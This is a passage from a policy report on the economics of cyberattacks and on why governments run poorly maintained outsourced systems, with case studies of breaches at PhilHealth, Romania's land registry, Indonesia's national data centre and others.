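The model treats finding a flaw as the same as removing it. That is roughly true for the maker of a browser but false for the ministry, which cannot change the portal's code. As AI improves, the browser maker can get past the point of greatest risk and become safer, while the ministry only becomes less safe. Murphy and Stone raise a similar objection to the whole debate over whether AI favours attack or defence, which they say assumes that defenders will respond.

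Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. They add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would also favour defenders.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives early evidence from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave large American firms early access to Mythos Preview. It compares 13 of them with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

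However, the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so there was no visible sign yet that attackers were running out of flaws to exploit. Mosk also followed independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Attackers could also shift to software that the best models have not yet searched, though Mosk does not test this. The data also do not show whether customers installed the patches.

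Whether flaws run out also depends on how fast new ones appear. In Faghani's model, new code, updates and changed settings keep adding flaws, so one thorough search is not enough. Unlike most systems, the legacy portal gains few new flaws because hardly anyone changes its own code, so a complete search might find nearly all of them. But a search makes the portal safer only if somebody then removes the flaws, and attackers can exploit the same flaw repeatedly until then.

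Stronger defences may attract stronger attackers. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a defender and an attacker who both invest in AI, and finds that the defender's spending raises the attacker's return on AI because there is more defence to wear down. That suggests banks will face the most advanced attackers. A clinic without strong defences can lose its files to someone with much cheaper tools.

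### Do poor targets yield enough?

The clinic in the first table is barely worth attacking. If a successful attack brought in $15,000 instead of $20,000, the expected gain would be $4,500, less than the $5,000 cost. Herley gives several reasons to think criminals earn less than people suppose. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to move the money out of reach. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

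Those examples concern consumers, and a clinic that can't open its patients' records has a stronger reason to pay. AI can also increase what an attacker earns from small victims by reading their files closely, which was seldom worth a criminal's time. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had language models search half a million Enron emails for passwords. A model found more than 600, about twice as many as a standard tool. It cost $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the tool, but it could also recognise compromising personal matters that somebody might pay to keep private.

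The objection also doesn't account for harm, since a clinic that pays no ransom may still have to cancel appointments. The 2017 WannaCry attack brought in only about $250,000 in ransom but caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone.

### Is unusual code safer?

Schneier (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that software written for one organisation is harder to attack from outside because the attacker usually can't get a copy to study. In the expected-gain model, studying a system is a fixed cost that the attacker spreads over all the places that use it. If learning how a ministry's in-house system works costs $20,000, other costs are $5,000 and the expected gain is $30,000, the attacker can expect a profit of $5,000. If learning the system cost $30,000 instead, the attacker could expect to lose $5,000.

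The portal is not really in-house, since the supplier sold the same product to sixty other councils. Split among all 61 customers, the $20,000 is about $330 each. Few friendly researchers examine products this obscure, but enough organisations use them to make an attack worthwhile. Code that only one organisation uses is better protected, but it often contains standard parts, and attackers got into Equifax's own web application through one of them. Schneier also expects attackers to concentrate on legacy software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably patch them.

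### Attackers who do not seek profit

Governments attack to gather information or cause disruption, so profit does not predict their choices. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues left governments out of their 2025 analysis because they thought governments already had the experts they needed and would gain little from the models of the time. The Chinese ARTEX campaign has since made that view outdated.

The model still works if the gain is whatever the target is worth to the attacker. If a rival government values the ministry's records at $5 million, a 15% chance of getting them is worth $750,000, seven and a half times the expected gain from the bank. Such a ministry was worth attacking at the old cost too, so cheaper attacks change less for it. The change is greater for councils and clinics that intelligence agencies didn't have the staff to attack, because AI lets agencies pursue lower-priority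 targets.

Outsiders can rarely tell how a state values a target, so its choices are hard to predict. Investigators attributed WannaCry to North Korea, but the attack's purpose is still unclear.

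## Why do governments buy systems that nobody maintains?

The ministry in the example got one page of maintenance terms because almost everyone involved in the purchase had a reason to keep them short. The best evidence on those reasons comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), which drew on more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations.

### Paying for the launch

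Suppose two companies bid to build the portal. One asks for $5 million, which includes automated tests, documentation and a design that makes components easy to replace. The other asks for $4 million and leaves these out. Claimants would see the same web pages on launch day, and the ministry can't tell the designs apart. A rule that gives the contract to the lowest bidder favours the portal that will be harder to maintain, and the company that lost learns to leave out the same things next time.

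A company can also bid less than the work will cost and plan to recover the money by charging for later changes, when it no longer faces competing bids. British public bodies spent over 50% more with managed service providers in 2023 than their contracts specified. The UK government's review lists changes of scope among the causes but does not show how much of the extra spending the suppliers had planned.

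Budget rules also favour launching a system over maintaining it. Governments usually separate capital, which pays for lasting assets, from running costs such as salaries. The ministry can present the portal as a $4 million asset and obtain the capital once. The $400,000 a year for maintenance comes out of running costs, where it competes every year with benefits officers' pay. In Britain, running costs made up 43% to 46% of the new digital funding for departments that officials reviewed in 2020 and 2021, against a public-sector benchmark of 78%. Well-maintained software increasingly comes as a subscription, which is a running cost, so these rules also push ministries towards owning software they can't afford to maintain.

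Organisations can approve money for maintenance and then spend it on something else. Half of those surveyed said their organisations frequently moved repair budgets to other work. The UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* also found that maintenance often lacked funding and that financial pressure led organisations to prioritise short-term savings.

Aid projects can create the same problem. A donor that pays for a hospital's records system often has a fixed budget and an end date, and can report success once the system is delivered. The health ministry then has to pay for licences, hosting and staff, which it may never have budgeted for. The donor's experts, who know the system best, leave at about the same time.

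### The supplier's position after the launch

Before the ministry signs a contract, competition limits what a supplier can charge. Afterwards, if the supplier keeps the source code, the main limit on the price of a change to the portal is what it would cost the ministry to replace the portal or do without the change. If a replacement would cost $6 million, the ministry may accept a bill of $40,000 for a week's work. English councils have a similar problem with software for children's social care. They buy from three main providers and keep each system for a median of ten years, and the UK government found that the providers have little incentive to improve their products.

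Contracts often also cap a supplier's liability, which limits what it must pay after a failure. Suppose the portal's supplier would owe at most $400,000 for a breach that costs the ministry and claimants $20 million. Extra security work at $100,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of such a breach from 5% to 1%. On average, the work would prevent $800,000 of losses a year, but only $16,000 of those losses would fall on the supplier. The supplier might still do the work to protect its reputation, but reputation matters less when its customers can't easily leave.

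### The people on the buyer's side

The ministry could negotiate better terms if its staff understood the portal. In the UK government's survey, only 28% of leaders thought their organisation had the skills to monitor suppliers and make them perform. Digital and data specialists make up 2% of council staff, half the benchmark. A government cybersecurity specialist typically earns 35% less than a private-sector one, and about half of digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024. Limits on permanent posts lead departments to hire contractors, who cost about three times as much a year as permanent staff and take their knowledge with them when they leave.

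Even skilled officials gain little from maintaining systems. A minister can get publicity for opening a new portal but not for preventing a breach, and the consequences of neglect often fall on a successor. According to the same review, leaders are "not paid, promoted, or valued" for making services reliable or reducing risk. A senior NHS leader told the reviewers that priorities change at least once a year and that ministers' wishes always take priority over repair work.

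Corruption strengthens several of these incentives. An official who takes a share of each contract earns more from buying a new system than from maintaining an old one, and has a reason to accept bad work. *The missing piece*, by the African policy institute AFIDEP, calls public procurement the area most susceptible to corruption and cites an estimate that corruption of all kinds costs African economies almost $10 billion a year. The estimate has no separate figure for software, but bad software is easier to hide than a bad road because few people can inspect it.

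### How a patch stalls

Under a fixed-scope contract, the supplier must deliver a list of features and can charge extra for anything else. Suppose somebody publishes a patch for one of the free components in the portal. The following delays are invented, but each could happen without anyone being unusually lazy.

| Step | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody has the job of watching for flaws, so an official hears of this one by chance | 14 |
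| Request | The supplier replies that the portal still works as specified, so the patch is a paid change | 7 |
| Price | The supplier finds that the new component needs changes elsewhere in the portal and quotes $40,000 | 21 |
| Money | The ministry has no budget line for maintenance and must take the money from something else | 45 |
| Approval | A board meets, and lawyers amend the contract | 30 |
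| Work | The supplier's developers fit the job in between other customers' projects and test it | 28 |
| Installation | The ministry waits for a night when it makes no payments | 10 |

The process takes 155 days, and the first 117 pass before a programmer starts work. Faster programming would shorten only one of the seven steps. By contrast, AI models have turned recent browser patches into exploits within two days.

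The price is hard to negotiate because nobody at the ministry can judge whether the work should cost $40,000 or $10,000. Sixty councils also use the product, and once one customer has paid for the patch, the supplier can install it for the others at little extra cost. Each customer therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay first.

Approval can be slow for much smaller sums. The UK government found processes that sent a £90 software licence to a technology assurance board. The driver and vehicle agency, DVLA, needed money for an urgent change in the law, so it delayed repairs to a system that assessors had rated as high risk.

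A ministry can approve a change in a day if senior people agree that it is an emergency, but they may not see a patch for a flaw that nobody has yet exploited as one. Under a subscription that includes security updates, the supplier can install the patch for every customer without asking for more money, so most of the steps in the table are no longer needed.

### PhilHealth, 2023

On the morning of 22 September 2023, staff at the Philippine Health Insurance Corporation (PhilHealth), the country's state health insurer, turned on their computers and found a ransom demand from a criminal group called Medusa. The attack hit 96 computers, about a tenth of those at headquarters, according to Insurance Journal's *Hacked Philippine Health Insurer Didn’t Have Cyber Protection Software* (2023). PhilHealth refused to pay the $300,000 ransom. Staff worked offline for several days, and the website returned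 on 29 September.

On 5 October the group published more than 600 gigabytes of files. The National Privacy Commission's *NPC Takes Firm Stand* reported that the files expanded to 734 gigabytes and included sensitive personal information. PhilHealth had first said that no personal or medical information had leaked. The government later put the number of people affected at 42,089,693, according to Greig's *Philippine lawmakers grill health agency executive over breach affecting 42 million people*. At a hearing in 2024, a PhilHealth executive admitted that the agency still had not notified each of them, although the law required it to.

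PhilHealth had no working antivirus software on the day of the attack. GMA Network reported that the subscription had expired on 15 April, while a PhilHealth executive told Bloomberg that the contract had ended in May. If the April date is correct, PhilHealth had been without the software for 160 days. In *PhilHealth blames hack on new procurement rules*, the chief operating officer, Eli Santos, attributed the failure to renew to "strict compliance" with purchasing rules.

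PhilHealth first cited Resolution 05-2022 of the Government Procurement Policy Board, which sets purchasing rules for Philippine public bodies. *Procurement board clarifies rules on software subscription* (Villanueva, 2023) reports the board's reply that this resolution covered only online subscriptions with no local seller, and PhilHealth already had a local supplier. The board said that PhilHealth could have held an open tender, used one of several alternative methods, or renewed the contract under Resolution 06-2022.

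PhilHealth then said it had meant Resolution 06-2022. That rule lets agencies renew routine services without a new tender for up to a year at a time and up to three years in total, including the original contract. A spokesman said in *PhilHealth pressed more to explain data theft, leakage* that this limit had forced PhilHealth to hold a new tender. The tender failed because the bidders did not meet some of the technical requirements.

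The limit can explain why PhilHealth needed a tender, but not why it went without protection for months. PhilHealth said the tender failed in 2022, well before the subscription ran out. After the attack, it accepted a free 30-day trial from its antivirus company and expected to let a new supplier start work within about three weeks. Approvals are easier in an emergency, so the earlier purchase might have been slower. But the trial suggests that PhilHealth could have found temporary cover if someone had made it a priority.

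It is less clear whether the lapse caused the breach. Nobody had publicly established how the criminals got in, and a former technology ministry official thought an employee might have answered a phishing email. Antivirus software might not have stopped the ransomware. PhilHealth also maintained that the data was stolen from employees' workstations, not its main servers. If so, staff were keeping large amounts of members' data on ordinary computers, and renewing the subscription would not have changed that. PhilHealth later reported that a consultant had reviewed gaps in its equipment inventory, encryption and vulnerability management.

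PhilHealth faced only a small fine. A privacy commission official said in The Philippine Star's *PhilHealth negligence eyed in data breach* (2023) that fines could reach 5 million pesos, less than a third of the 17 million pesos the criminals had demanded. The risk was greater for individual executives, because the commission's investigators recommended charges against PhilHealth's whole executive committee, according to *NPC readies charges vs PhilHealth officials for data leak* (2023), a newspaper column based on an unreleased report.

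One member of Congress responded by calling for the Asian Development Bank, the World Bank and Japan's aid agency to help pay for capital investment in cybersecurity. PhilHealth may well have needed better equipment, but a capital grant would not have paid to renew its antivirus subscription, which was a running cost.

The renewal rule survived a later reform of procurement law. The procurement board (GPPB) presents renewal as a way to continue services, such as IT support, without a completely new purchase. *Circular Letter No. 2025-6* (2025), from the budget department (DBM), still limits most renewals to one year each. It exempts office rent and telecommunications and lets the board add other exceptions. An agency that buys protection through a renewable contract must therefore remember to renew it every year unless the board exempts that service.

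Chi (2024) reports that most Philippine agencies did not respond when the technology ministry, DICT, told them about vulnerabilities in their systems. A DICT official suggested counting their responses in the scorecards that measure how well agencies are run, which would give managers a reason to care. In November 2026, DICT itself was among ten agencies that had reported data breaches to the privacy commission (Newsbytes.PH, *NPC confirms data breach reports from 10 gov't agencies*, 2026). A month later, the commission ordered 11 public bodies, including DICT, to explain why they had missed the deadline for full breach reports (Newsbytes.PH, *NPC flags DICT, PSA, 9 others over missing full data breach reports*, 2026).

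### Would governments do better on their own?

A ministry that builds its own portal avoids the supplier's charges, but it still has the same budget rules and ministers. DVLA has trained its own programmers and engineers since 2015, and the UK government presents it as a good example. But it also put off repairing a high-risk system to pay for implementing a change in the law. A ministry that can't match private salaries may have to choose between a mediocre supplier and having no one to do the work.

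Older systems tend to be less secure, whoever owns them. Pang and Tanriverdi (2017), in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, compared security incidents at US federal agencies from 2012 to 2015 with how the agencies spent their technology budgets. Each additional percentage point of the budget that went to new systems was associated with 5% fewer incidents. If that held over a wider range, an agency that spent 30% of its budget on new systems would have about 40% fewer incidents than one that spent 20%. The finding is evidence against some officials' argument that very old systems were safe because few hackers understood them.

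Agencies that moved legacy systems to the cloud also had fewer incidents. This is some of the most relevant evidence for outsourcing, but it does not prove that the move reduced incidents. Well-managed agencies may be both more likely to modernise and better at security. Agencies that look less carefully for incidents will also report fewer.

The research on hiring outside security experts is mixed. *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017) found that American universities that outsourced their security were less likely to suffer a breach, after correcting for other differences that might affect their risk. Rice Business' *The Data Security Paradox*, which summarises research by Sharad Borle and Ravi Sen, warns that outsourcing security can make data more vulnerable. It also reports that some kinds of security spending are associated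 with a higher risk of data theft. One possible reason is that organisations facing more attacks spend more on defence.

Li, Yoo and Kettinger (2021), in *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments*, found that security spending reduced breaches at less digitalised American hospitals but increased them at highly digitalised ones. None of these studies compares two similar public portals, one run by a ministry and the other by a supplier with a fixed-scope contract. A university that hires experts to monitor its network buys a different service from a ministry that hires a company to build a website and keep its servers running.

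A large cloud company is better able than the ministry to employ specialists around the clock, replace old machines and patch the software it controls. But it usually does not maintain the code its customers bring. Most British departments that moved to the cloud copied their systems across with little redesign, and a move like that would have carried over a flaw in the portal's upload page. Everyone who answered the UK government's survey used one of the same two leading cloud providers, often in the same default locations, so a single regional failure could interrupt many services.

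A dedicated supplier does not always have better security staff. After an attack exposed data on 1.5 million patients in Singapore, an inquiry found that the hospitals' technology company lacked adequate security awareness, resources and training, according to Withers' *Contractor data leaks in Singapore*.

For the ministry, then, the choice of supplier and contract probably matters more than whether to outsource at all.

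### Contract terms that could help

Lawyers and security specialists recommend several terms for contracts like the ministry's. Each addresses one of the incentives above, but any of them can fail.

| Term | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Funded upkeep | The buyer reserves money to maintain the system for its whole life | A later government spends the money on something else |
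| Patch deadlines | The supplier installs urgent patches within a set number of days at no extra charge | The penalty costs less than the work, or no patch exists |
| Code escrow | A neutral third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier fails or stops support | The stored copy is out of date, or nobody else can make it work |
| Exit rights | The supplier hands over the data in a usable form and helps its successor at an agreed price | The buyer can't afford a successor, or no other company wants the job |
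| Audit | The supplier lets the buyer's experts inspect and test the system | The buyer has no experts |

Patch deadlines and funded upkeep would shorten the delays in the earlier table the most. If the ministry has already paid for security patches, the supplier does not need to quote a price and the ministry does not need to find money or amend the contract, which would remove 103 of the 155 days. The supplier would also have a reason to watch for flaws itself, since it would pay a penalty for a late patch. Escrow does less for routine patching because the ministry gets the code only after the supplier has failed or left.

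JD Supra's *Don't Become a Target* advises customers to secure the right to audit whether a supplier follows the law and its own security policies, as well as whether it has completed the listed tasks. It also recommends that customers regularly receive the results of tests of the supplier's ability to detect intruders.

The supplier may have a reason not to look for intruders. *Outsourcing Information Security* models a contract in which neither side can be sure whether a breach has happened, because finding one takes effort. A company paid both to prevent and to detect breaches has a strong disincentive to detect them, since each discovery can count against its prevention work. Hiring a different company for detection reduces this problem, but the ministry relies on one supplier for both.

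There is little direct evidence that any of these terms reduces breaches. Pang and Tanriverdi found that strong controls, such as close monitoring, strict access rules and staff training, reduced the risk from agencies' legacy systems. This is indirect support, because a contract could require the same controls from a supplier. The new American repair deadlines for suppliers of government cloud services are not yet mandatory, so they have produced no results.

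The terms also cost money, so if they are optional, a bidder that includes them looks expensive and loses to one that does not. A buyer therefore has to require them of every bidder. Small buyers may need to negotiate together. The UK government found that Britain's 320 or so councils mostly negotiate their own technology agreements, and that less than half of public digital spending with outside companies goes through the central purchasing body's agreements. If the ministry and its sixty councils bought patches jointly, each could pay about $660 of the $40,000 bill, and none would gain by waiting for another to pay.

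A buyer has the most power to ask for these terms before it signs, while several companies still want the work. The ministry could raise them the next time it renews the hosting, but nobody else can run the portal, so the supplier can refuse or charge heavily.

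## What have breaches of outsourced government systems shown?

Between 2022 and 2026, attackers breached important government systems in Costa Rica, Albania, Indonesia, Morocco, Senegal and Romania. Nobody has established that AI played a decisive part in any of these breaches, unlike in the AI-assisted breach of Mexican agencies. The six cases therefore show which weaknesses attackers could already use without AI, and whether outside suppliers made things worse.

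### A register has no competitor

Romania's land registry, ANCPI, records who owns each property and whether it is mortgaged. On 14 July 2026 a ransomware attack disabled e-Terra, the platform that notaries and officials use to read and change those records. The registry is fully digital, so ANCPI could not register new sales, process existing applications or issue the extracts that people need to sell a home or register a mortgage, according to The Record's *Romania races to restore land registry after cyberattack disrupts property market*. Romanians who wanted to buy a flat that week had no other land registry to use, whereas customers of a bank whose systems fail can at least open an account elsewhere.

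The outage came weeks before Romania was due to raise value-added tax on new homes from 9% to 21%. A buyer who missed the deadline on a home priced at 500,000 lei before tax would owe 60,000 lei more.

The Diplomat reported that ANCPI first expected e-Terra to return on 19 July. It came back on 11 August, four weeks after the attack, at first only for ANCPI's staff, local registration offices and notaries (Dumitrescu, *Romania’s land registration application e-Terra restarted after ransomware attack*, 2026). In early September, ANCPI's deputy director told a parliamentary hearing that full service should resume by the following week (Agerpres, *Parliament/IT committee hearings*, 2026).

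Other services depend on registers too. The attack on ANCPI also affected the national farm register and the map portals that town halls use. In Ukraine, an attack hit the justice ministry's registers in December 2024. The register of companies resumed work in January and began sending data again to the tax service, the statistics service and the pension fund, 112.ua reported. Those bodies had gone weeks without fresh data from the register, though they had not necessarily been breached themselves.

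A register must also be correct, which makes it slow to reopen. If a land registry reopens with the wrong owners listed for some properties, the courts may spend years sorting out the sales that follow. ANCPI said it would keep the affected systems isolated until it had dealt with every weakness it had found. The government later planned to restart the existing version and update it afterwards. Iorgoveanu (2026), in *Government "cosmeticizes" the IT disaster at the Cadastre*, objected that this could leave some of the same flaws in place, and that moving the applications to the government's cloud would not fix faulty code. But every extra week of checking would have delayed more sales.

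A paper procedure for urgent cases would have made that choice easier. Adrian Vascu, a business adviser quoted in Help Net Security's *Romania’s land registry hit by cyber attack, data allegedly for sale* (2026), saw the outage as a sign of the deeper problem of digital systems built without backup arrangements.

### Losing the data and losing the system

Indonesia lost many services at once because it had put them in one data centre. On 20 June 2024 criminals encrypted files at a temporary national data centre in Surabaya. A subsidiary of the state-controlled company Telkom ran the centre for the communications ministry. By the government's later count, the attack disrupted 282 central and local bodies. Travellers queued at airports while the immigration systems were down. Immigration officials restored their main services within days by moving them to another host, but some other bodies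 waited for weeks.

The criminals demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay. The head of the national cybersecurity agency told parliament that about 98% of the data at the centre had no backup. The centre could have made copies, but the ministry let each agency decide whether to use that service, and the minister said many had not because of tight budgets. In early July the gang apologised and released a free key to unlock the files, which was the best hope of recovery for agencies without a copy elsewhere.

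Romania was better prepared in this respect. ANCPI regularly copied its core records to a second site in Brașov, and the national cybersecurity directorate (DNSC) found no sign that the attacker had compromised the main database, according to the summary of DNSC's interim report in Actualitatea prahoveană's *Raport DNSC după atacul cibernetic la Cadastru*. But the attacker had deleted about 100 of ANCPI's 1,083 virtual machines (programs that each act as a separate computer), encrypted critical servers and deleted backup files. ANCPI still had its property records but had to rebuild much of what people needed to use them.

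The head of Romania's National Cyberint Centre, Anton Rog, gave a much higher figure at the hearing of about 1,000 virtual servers deleted by the attacker. ANCPI had close to that many in total, so Rog may have confused the total with the number deleted.

Neither country had a full copy of the system that the intruder could not reach. A backup on the same network does little good if an intruder can delete it with an administrator's password. An owner also needs to practise restoring the whole service, since ANCPI had the data in Brașov but still did not know how long it would take to rebuild e-Terra.

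### Weaknesses that people already knew about

In May 2021, attackers entered an internet-facing Albanian government server through a flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft had released a patch in 2019, but nobody had installed it on the server. Microsoft, CISA and the FBI investigated the attack and found that the intruders had access for about 14 months and copied government email for much of that time. They attributed the attack to groups linked to the Iranian state. Iran denied involvement.

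On 15 July 2022 the attackers encrypted and wiped some of the government's machines, and Albania shut down its public-service portal and other government websites. Microsoft estimated that the destructive stage affected less than 10% of the network, and most services returned within days. However, less than three months earlier the government had moved nearly all its services online and closed its in-person counters, so people had few alternatives during the outage.

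In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry. AdvIntel, an American security company that monitored Conti, concluded that the attackers probably got in with stolen log-in details. The ministry switched off its tax and customs platforms for about two months, and customs officials went back to paper. Estimates at the time put the losses to businesses at about $30 million a day. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency when he took office in May and said the attacks had reached 27 public bodies. At the end of May a second group, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals. The fund turned off its digital patient records, and tens of thousands of patients lost appointments.

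Romania's registry had both kinds of weakness. DNSC's deputy director, Ionuț-Andrei Iacoboaei, told the hearing that ANCPI had vulnerable systems, missing security updates and passwords reused across accounts. He said it was "not a highly sophisticated attack". One of the flaws had been publicly known since 2021. Antivirus software ran on employees' computers but not on the servers that ran the main applications, and some firewalls were so old that their makers no longer supported them. The attacker was inside for more than 86 hours before staff noticed.

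Rog said his centre had found critical vulnerabilities at ANCPI in 2021 and had warned the agency, its ministry and the prime minister of the day. According to the intelligence service's records, ANCPI never officially replied. The centre sent 1,304 such warnings to public institutions between 2021 and 2026. DNSC separately told 2,400 institutions about more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, or about 17 each on average. A better search tool could have found more vulnerabilities, but ANCPI had not acted on the warnings it already had.

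DNSC's director, Dan Cîmpean, told the Romanian news site G4Media that the attacker, who uses the name ByteToBreach, seemed to be a criminal who breaks into poorly protected systems for money rather than an agent of a foreign state.

### Data that nobody can reissue

A bank can cancel a stolen card and send a new one. A state can reprint an identity card, but it can't give the holder new fingerprints, a new date of birth or a different salary history. The law also requires people to provide this information.

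Morocco's social security fund, CNSS, collects salary records from employers across the private sector. In April 2025 a group calling itself JabaRoot DZ published files on Telegram that appeared to cover nearly two million employees and about 500,000 companies. Those numbers come from the leaked files, not from an official inquiry. CNSS confirmed an attack but said that many of the documents were false, inaccurate or incomplete. It did not report a long interruption of service. Most of the harm came from exposing salaries to neighbours, rivals and criminals. Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got in.

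Senegal's case is even less clear. Its agency DAF, part of the interior ministry, produces the national identity card with the help of the Malaysian company IRIS. In an email that later became public, IRIS said intruders had entered two of DAF's servers on 19 January 2026 and taken card personalisation data from one of them. A ransomware group claimed to have biometric records. DAF suspended card production in early February, and the authorities maintained that citizens' personal data was intact. Senegal has almost 20 million people, but only the attackers have said how much data they took, and their claim is poor evidence because a bigger one makes a ransom easier to collect. The email deserves more weight because IRIS had no obvious reason to invent a breach at its own customer.

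First official statements can also be wrong. In the week after the Romanian attack, Cîmpean said investigators had found no evidence that anyone had stolen personal data. DNSC's interim report later estimated that the attacker had copied about two million records of people who used the registry's payment platform, including names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The government's press release of late July advised those people to change their passwords but, as Iorgoveanu pointed out, did not plainly say that the attacker had taken the passwords.

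The government's claim that the property records were intact was better supported. Romania Insider's *Romania confirms ransomware attack on cadastre agency, no timeline for full recovery* (2026) noted that the government did not explain what leverage the criminals still had if the records were intact. They could have demanded money for the user data or for ending the outage. One firewall kept its connection records for only seven minutes, so investigators could learn little from a lack of traces there about an intrusion that lasted three and a half days.

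The six cases compare as follows.

| Case | Known or likely weakness | Interruption | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Stolen log-in details, according to a security company | Tax and customs platforms, about two months | Tens of thousands lost medical appointments |
| Albania, 2022 | A patch missing for two years | Public-service portal, several days | No reliable count |
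| Indonesia, 2024 | A poorly protected password, according to a minister; no backups | 282 public bodies, for days or weeks | No reliable count |
| Morocco, 2025 | Not publicly established | No long outage reported | Nearly 2 million, judging by the leaked files |
| Senegal, 2026 | Not publicly established | Card production, for an unclear period | Only attackers' claims |
| Romania, 2026 | Missing patches and reused passwords | Land registry, four weeks for notaries and about two months in full | About 2 million user records, plus stalled property sales |

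Little is known about how much the governments spent on recovery. The Costa Rican estimate covers lost business, not repairs, and the Romanian officials whose testimony Agerpres reported gave no figure. Costa Rica and Albania also received foreign help, so their own spending would not show the whole cost. Without these numbers, a finance ministry can't easily judge how much prevention would have been worth.

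### Who was supposed to maintain the systems?

Romania has the best public record of this, partly because it has to publish its contracts. ANCPI hired one small company to maintain its security software. The award notice, TED's *Servicii de protecție împotriva atacurilor cibernetice și a virușilor informatici* (2026), shows that two companies bid and that price was the only criterion. The agreement was worth at most 1.48 million lei over four years for up to 4,500 users, which is less than 7 lei per user a month. It covered updates to the existing security software, technical support and regular checks that the software was working.

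ANCPI bought this service in a series of separate orders. In January 2024 it signed for the next 11 months, and in February 2025 for the next ten. At the end of March 2026 it was still ordering one month at a time, and Iorgoveanu reports another order on 30 April. The notice gives no reason, though a late state budget could produce this pattern. The monthly orders do not show that protection ever lapsed, but a company with four weeks of guaranteed work has little reason to plan improvements that take six months.

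A different company had a contract worth 15.77 million lei to maintain e-Terra. The two contracts' existence doesn't establish who should have patched the parts that the attacker used. Radu Mihaiu, who chairs a parliamentary IT committee, said that some components had no maintenance contract. Such gaps can easily arise when an agency divides the work among companies. If one company maintains the application and another the security software, nobody may be responsible for a server that both depend on, unless a contract names it or the agency's own staff maintain it.

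Officials did not agree on who was responsible for this. The acting digital minister, Irineu Darău, called the isolation and quick repair of such vulnerabilities "entirely ANCPI's responsibility", in Agerpres' *Digital Transformation minister* (2026). He may be right legally, and a senator wanted ANCPI's president held accountable. But other bodies also knew or could have known about the problem. The ministry that oversees ANCPI had received the 2021 warning. Stan's *INVESTIGAȚIE Directoratul Național de Nesecuritate Cibernetică* (2026) reports that DNSC had not inspected the land registry or dozens of other important institutions. Iorgoveanu complained that the government's statement did not say who had to update the vulnerable components or who had accepted unsupported equipment.

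In November 2022, Albanian prosecutors asked a court to put five public IT officials under house arrest, arguing that they had failed to check the system's security and keep its protection up to date. In Indonesia, the senior official in charge of the data centre resigned. In 2025, prosecutors in Jakarta named five suspects in a corruption case over contracts for the temporary national data centres. The threat of punishment may make officials more careful, but they still can't secure a server that they lack the money or authority to replace. It may also lead them to delay reporting breaches.

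### Was outsourcing the cause?

Outsourcing caused a breach only if the institution would probably have avoided it by running the same system itself, with the same budget and managers. By that test, the evidence does not show that outsourcing was the main cause in any of the six cases.

| Case | Supplier's role | Would running it in-house have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Nobody has publicly traced the attacks to a supplier | Probably not, since the public bodies ran their own networks |
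| Albania | Secondary; prosecutors blamed public officials | Probably not |
| Indonesia | Ran the data centre | Perhaps with the password, but not with the missing backups |
| Morocco | Unclear | Unknown |
| Senegal | Helped to produce the cards | Unknown |
| Romania | Separate companies for e-Terra and the security software | Perhaps with the gaps between contracts, but not with the ignored warnings |

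The Indonesian breach comes closest to supporting the case against outsourcing, because an attack on one supplier's data centre stopped services at hundreds of agencies. But the damage spread because the agencies shared the centre, as they would have if civil servants had run it. The ministry decided to make backups optional. A contract that included backups for every agency would have helped more than a change of operator.

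In Romania, the contracts probably contributed to the breach, because ANCPI chose its security company on price alone and divided maintenance between companies. But ANCPI's employees could have answered the 2021 warning, demanded different passwords or asked why the servers had no antivirus software. They did not, so the agency might have run the whole system just as badly without suppliers.

The Senegal breach could still change this assessment, because the public evidence does not show whether the intruders entered through IRIS's connection to DAF or through DAF's own network. If an inquiry found that they had used IRIS's connection, this would be a clear case of a supplier creating the way in. If they had come through DAF's network, IRIS would have been another victim of its customer's weakness.

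These six cases also can't show how often outsourced systems fail. Suppliers had a clear role in three of them (Indonesia, Senegal and Romania). If half of all comparable government systems have such a supplier, we would expect three out of six even if outsourcing made no difference. If nine in ten have one, three would be surprisingly few. The six are also not a random sample. They are included because they failed badly enough to make international news, so the sample omits suppliers that reliably patch the systems they run.

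Missing patches and reused passwords recur in the breaches, but they are probably also common in systems that nobody has breached. The 2,400 Romanian institutions that DNSC warned had an average of 17 vulnerabilities each, and most of them did not lose their services for a month. Mihaiu said that dozens or even hundreds of institutions could end up in ANCPI's situation at any time. DNSC could test that by following all 2,400 for several years and recording which had suppliers, which repaired their flaws and which were breached.

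## What happens when hospitals or banks share one weak supplier?

Romania's land registry had no competitor, so its breach stopped property sales across the country. Most hospitals and banks have neighbours that can take over some of their work after a breach, unless they all depend on the same supplier. The six main cases below date from 2016 to 2025. Nobody has reported that AI did much of the work in any of them, though it reportedly did in later attacks on banks in Ghana and South Korea.

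### Ireland, 2021

In March 2021 an employee of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. Intruders then spent eight weeks in the network. On 14 May they encrypted files with ransomware from Conti, the gang that attacked Costa Rica a year later, and demanded almost $20 million. The HSE did not pay. It switched off its whole network to contain the attack, so staff also lost access to systems the ransomware had not reached.

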